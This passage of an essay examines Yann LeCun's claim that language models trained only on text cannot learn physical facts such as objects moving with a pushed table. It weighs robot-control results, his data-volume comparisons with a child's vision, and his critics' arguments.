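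GPT-6.2 Astra can certainly describe where dirty dishes go, but it failed to grasp a plate and put it in a slot, which takes precise control as well as knowledge. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report from October 2026 on another simulated contest, describes a similar case. A model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly until the testers added an instruction to hold the handle, and then it lifted the pot without trouble. The report attributes the awkward grip to a lack of physical common sense. But many recipes mention pot handles, so the model had probably learned the fact and did not use it until prompted.

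The results also depend on how the model controls the robot. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) found that models moving a simulated arm step by step completed kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, at most 5.5% of the time. The models did far better when they could supervise a separate network already trained to move the arm, but they still had trouble remembering where things were and carrying out long plans without feedback.

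To avoid testing what models had read about, Berman and colleagues invented a pinball-like game in which the player has to keep a ball in the air. Newer models were on average no better than older ones at their first attempt at this game or at balancing a pendulum, except for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. But the newer models improved more on later attempts, after seeing what had happened. Much of the progress was therefore in learning from physical feedback, and less of it was in predicting what the ball or the pendulum would do.

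Even so, progress is fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models hold the top two places in an index of robot control, ahead of systems designed for robots. Across five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system could complete in at least four out of five attempts rose from 25% to 43% in three months.

These results cannot settle what a model could learn from text alone. GPT-6.2 Astra was trained on images as well as text, had a camera view of the scene and practised each task before scoring began. Its successes do not refute the narrow claim, because any of these advantages could have contributed to them. Its trouble with dishes does not support the claim either, because it occurred despite those advantages. A fair test would train two otherwise identical models, one on text and one on the same text plus images, and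 ask both the table question and its harder variants in words.

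## How LeCun and his critics read the results

LeCun does not seem to have replied publicly to anyone who cited the table example against him. He may have done so on X, where he posts often and old replies are hard to find.

The closest LeCun comes to an answer is a few general remarks from around November 2023, found in a collection of his posts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. He wrote that "Knowledge is not understanding" and that language models "don't even know how to climb stairs", and he warned people not to confuse "approximate retrieval" with reasoning. He commented "Beware of testing on the training set" when someone reported that GPT-4 could no longer tell chihuahuas from muffins after the layout of a well-known picture grid changed.

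In the table example, these remarks would mean that a model had stored the right answer without understanding it. The narrow claim would still be wrong, because LeCun had said that no text contained the answer.

### What became of the table

LeCun returned to Fridman's podcast in March 2024 for episode 416. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he mentioned a table again about 43 minutes in, while explaining how a machine could plan with a world model. He said people can predict that an object will fall if they open their hand, and that it will move if they push it on the table. If they push the table itself, he said, it is "probably not going to move with the same force". He presumably meant that a push strong enough to move a bottle is too weak to move a table.

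LeCun kept the table example but now used it to illustrate how people foresee the results of their actions. He did not say whether a language model could learn the same thing. The table does not seem to come up in his statements of 2025 and 2026. In his conversation with Manyika, his example of physical learning is a baby of about eight months in a highchair, who throws down one toy after another and watches them fall. He said that a helium balloon fascinates such babies because it breaks the rule they thought they had learned.

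LeCun had also become more cautious. When Fridman asked him in episode 416 whether a machine could build a world model by predicting words, he answered "most probably no". Fridman suggested that text conveys the physics implicitly. If he knocked over a mug, people would make fun of him, and a reader could work out from enough such jokes that mugs fall and break. LeCun replied that most of what babies learn about the world is "just not present in text, in any description, essentially". The word "most" allows that some text might cover his table example, a possibility his earlier phrase "no text in the world" had ruled out.

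LeCun granted that a model could probably learn from reading that nobody gets from New York to Paris by snapping their fingers, though presumably very few authors have written this down. If a model can work that out from what people write about travel, it is hard to see why it could not work out from stories about trays what happens to a phone on a table. LeCun thought a model would probably fail in some more complex scenarios. That is plausible, but he still conceded that text can teach some physical facts that nobody states.

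### A four-year-old's eyes

Since 2024 LeCun has relied mainly on a comparison between the text that models learn from and what a small child sees. He gave a recent version in an interview covered by IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report from 30 November. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A large model learns from 20 to 30 trillion of them, nearly all the public text on the internet, and each takes up about three bytes:

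20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 11 hours a day, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

LeCun rounds both totals to about 100 terabytes and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. He reached the same conclusion in March 2024 from very different figures:

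| | March 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of text | 10 trillion | 20 to 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 20 TB | 60 to 90 TB |
| Rate of the optic nerves | 20 MB per second | 2 MB per second |
| Total vision in 16,000 hours | about 1,150 TB | about 115 TB |
| Vision divided by text | about 58 | 1.3 to 1.9 |

Most of the change comes from the optic nerves. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a forum post that checked the 2024 figures, cites an estimate of 8.75 megabits a second for each eye, or roughly two megabytes a second for both. LeCun may have corrected his figure for similar reasons. In February 2025 he told a summit in Paris that a four-year-old had seen "as much data as the biggest LLM", Brodsky reports in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*.

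A gap of more than fifty to one seemed to show that text was tiny compared with experience. If LeCun's confidence rested on that gap, it should have fallen when the gap shrank to less than two to one. The new figures support a better argument, that text may run out long before sensory data does. Developers have already used nearly all the public text, while a single child takes in as much data through the eyes in four years, and cameras can record far more. This argument is about the supply of data and doesn't settle how much physics the existing text contains.

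Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. At two megabytes a second, a child who stares at a ceiling for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, the same amount of data as 2.4 billion tokens of text. The forum post suggests that a child's visual data probably contains orders of magnitude less information than the raw total. In episode 416, Fridman raised the related objection that language is already highly compressed.

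LeCun agreed that language might carry more information for its size, but thought this made it worse material for self-supervised learning. A system that learns by predicting hidden parts of its data needs visible parts that help it predict them. It can learn nothing from a string of random digits, because the string has no redundancy. A video of a rolling ball is highly redundant, since each frame largely determines the next, and the rule connecting the frames is the physics LeCun wants a machine to learn. "The more redundancy there is in the data," he said, the more of its structure such a system can capture.

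This is a good answer to the complaint that vision is repetitive, but it does not justify the comparison of byte counts, because a hundred copies of the same video are extremely redundant and teach no more than one. Text also clearly has enough redundancy for the method to work. LeCun said in the same interview that it "works really well for text", and that ten years of trying to predict video pixel by pixel had essentially failed.

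Children who are blind from birth also complicate a comparison based on vision. They receive none of the 115 terabytes of visual data, yet they learn that things on a table move when the table does. LeCun's answer, which Brodsky quotes, is that "for blind children, it's touch." In episode 416, he estimated that touch carries about as much data as vision. A child who could neither see nor feel tables would be a closer match for a text-only model, but nobody can run that experiment.

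The totals have little to do with the table question. The sentence "If you push a table, the things on it usually move too" takes up less than 60 bytes. A corpus could lack nearly everything a child has seen and still contain that sentence, or many stories that imply it.

### Driving lessons and dishwashers

LeCun also bases his argument on what machines cannot do. In episode 416 he recalled Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that chess and calculus are easy for computers but things people do without thinking are hard. LeCun said language models could pass the bar exam, yet no system could learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, or learn in one go to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, as a 10-year-old can.

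LeCun knew that machines could drive, and his driving example is about how quickly they learn. In one of the posts collected on Hugging Face, he welcomed a report that the robotaxi company Waymo had about a quarter of the accident rate of the average insured driver, but noted that its cars relied on detailed maps, many kinds of sensors and a decade of data collection. Teenagers also have a long preparation, because they have spent 17 years watching the world.

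Fridman asked whether a language model might already know how to drive or load a dishwasher but be unable to process visual data. LeCun said "the short answer is no". Developers could attach a vision system to a language model, but he called such combinations "hacks" because they did not learn from video or understand intuitive physics, "at least not at the moment".

He has since put it more strongly. "They are completely helpless when it comes to the physical world," he told an audience on 1 April 2026, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). The humanoid trials that November showed this was an exaggeration, but the dishwasher was a good example, since nearly every model in the trials failed at it.

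Those models had also learned from images, so their failures with dishes are better evidence for another of LeCun's views, that predicting tokens is the wrong way to learn about the world whatever the tokens represent. In 2022 he criticised training on text alone. By 2024 he was also criticising models that learned from pictures, and the two criticisms need separate evidence. If a language model with a camera could load the dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen after one demonstration, that would be strong evidence against the later criticism. Testing the earlier one would require a model that learned only from text and received the scene as a written description.

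### The case against LeCun

The critics are very probably right about the table example. LeCun said "never", even for a model as powerful as anyone could make it, but ordinary successors to GPT-3 apparently passed within about a year. Aschenbrenner draws the lesson that "you should never bet against deep learning". LeCun never bet against deep learning, but it is fair to ask why he was wrong about an example he considered completely obvious.

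Fridman raised a similar point in episode 416. He said that everything LeCun said made sense, but that if he had applied it three years earlier, he would not have predicted the success of language models. This criticism is more serious than the failure of one example, because LeCun uses the same intuition about what people bother to write down to judge the rest of physical common sense.

LeCun answered that the models' success made sense to him because they use self-supervised learning, which he had advocated for years. But he told Manyika that he had not expected the method to succeed mainly in language.

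Another argument from the interview has also aged badly. LeCun said that every token a model produces carries some risk of leading it away from any reasonable answer. If the risk is *e* for each token and the errors are independent, the chance of still being on track after *n* tokens is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

If each token independently has a one in a thousand risk of introducing an error, the chance that an answer is still correct is 37% after 1,000 tokens and less than one in 20,000 after 10,000. LeCun admitted that independence was "a very strong assumption". Models such as DeepSeek-R1 now write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, which makes them more accurate, partly because they can correct earlier mistakes. LeCun had expected systems that plan their answers to have a design "extremely different" from that of existing language models, but R1 still produces one token after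 another.

Last, the critics charge that LeCun changed the standard. In 2022 the test was whether a model could learn a fact about a table. On 24 April 2026, LeCun (2026) replied to the writer Benjamin Todd on X that a future full of robots would need world models and "zero-shot planning", which means planning for a situation without having trained on it. He added that he had never said language models were not useful, "particularly with all the bells and whistles" that developers were adding. He told Manyika that systems which generate many candidate answers and select the best are "no longer pure LLMs". If every improvement means a system is no longer a pure LLM, no improved system's success can count against his claims about pure LLMs.

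In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini retracts his earlier view that language models were toys. He had kept that view even after PaLM learned to explain jokes, which he found cute while he waited for something more impressive. He writes, "I was wrong. I have changed my mind." LeCun does not appear to have said anything similar about his table example.

The charge is only partly fair. LeCun's wider standard has hardly changed, since he was already talking about house cats and 20 hours of driving lessons in the 2022 interview. He dropped an easy test that models had passed and kept the hard ones they had not. He should have acknowledged this, but giving up a bad example did not oblige him to give up everything he had used it to illustrate.

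LeCun's general reply to language models' successes is that they cover familiar questions. In episode 416, he said that developers can tune a model on perhaps 80% of what people ask, but that it will produce nonsense on the enormous range of other prompts. He told Manyika much the same in 2026, saying that a system that seemed brilliant can appear to lack "a super basic notion" because nobody trained it for that version of the question.

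This reply cannot defend the narrow claim, which is wrong whether GPT-3.5 had read the answer or inferred it. It is more useful as a warning against reading too much into one success. That warning would gain a lot of support if text-only models kept answering the original question correctly but did no better than chance when the object is a ball or hangs from the ceiling, and if larger models did not improve. It would lose support if models came to make mistakes on newly written physical questions as rarely as people do.

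### Answering and understanding

The best defence of LeCun is that a language model can write a correct sentence without having a world model. A waiter who has to drag a café table covered with full glasses across a terrace needs to know more than that things on a table move with it. The waiter has to predict what a particular pull will do to this table on this floor, imagine a gentler pull if the first would cause a spill, and choose one that works. LeCun describes planning this way, and says in episode 416 that engineers have planned rocket trajectories by the same principle since the early 1960s.

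LeCun accepts that language models can handle the part of a plan that fits into words. A model could plan a trip from New York to Paris, he said, "if you train it for it". But he said it could not plan how to stand up from a chair, because nobody can describe millisecond-by-millisecond muscle control in language. On this view, his thesis was sound but the table was a bad example. Text might lack most physical knowledge even if it contains the kind that fits in a sentence.

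Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind shares at least part of this view. In a paper that IT之家 compares with it, he argues that AI systems need to run simulations with virtual bodies to develop physical intuition before they derive formulas or write code. LeCun accepts simulated worlds as a form of grounding.

Critics can answer that LeCun's 2022 claim was about something simpler, a fact that anyone can put into words. The distinction between answering and understanding is also of little use if no answer can count as understanding. Scott Alexander made this complaint about Gary Marcus in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*. As Alexander understands him, Marcus would consider even a model that could answer every reasoning problem to be something like a giant lookup table. Alexander replies that people's world models are complicated and messy, so a language model that makes strange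 mistakes may still have a world model.

Fridman pressed LeCun on the same point, arguing that producing one token at a time need not be shallow if the model has a sophisticated internal picture of the world. LeCun replied that this assumes the model has such a picture. He was right, but his own view assumes that the model lacks one, and neither of them could settle the question by describing how the model produces its output.

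Researchers could learn more from an experiment with the waiter's problem. They could give a text-only model a written description of the table's weight, the friction under the glasses and the distance to cover, then let it choose the pulls in a simulator. If its pulls kept new arrangements of glasses safe about as often as people's pulls did, it would be hard to maintain that the model could only talk about tables. If it explained friction correctly but kept breaking the glasses, LeCun's distinction would look right. The experiment would not test muscle control, which he considers the harder part.

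LeCun is now trying to show that his own approach does better. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and he raised a reported $1 billion for AMI Labs. This gives him a financial interest in language models being a dead end, although he held that opinion long before he had a company. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him saying in May 2025, while he was still at Meta, that scaling language models up to human level is "just not going to happen".

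Some evidence supports LeCun's alternative. In episode 416 he described preliminary signs that V-JEPA, a model trained to predict missing parts of videos in abstract form, could detect when an object impossibly vanished or jumped. On 29 October 2026 he and Randall Balestriero published a study claiming that a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. In *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, Cadot (2026) reports that an AI influencer promptly declared that LeCun had been right. If the result holds up, it would be a good reason to work on such models, but it would not show that the larger model had learned no physics, which the narrow claim required.

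Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, does not consider the idea new. He told Brodsky that AI has used world models since the 1950s. He also doubts that current deep learning can get from raw images to deep physical concepts, an objection that applies equally to systems trained on video and those trained on text. In his account, people took tens of thousands of years to get from what they saw to Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, gradually forming concepts and turning them into mathematics. He said he had seen nothing like that process in deep learning systems.
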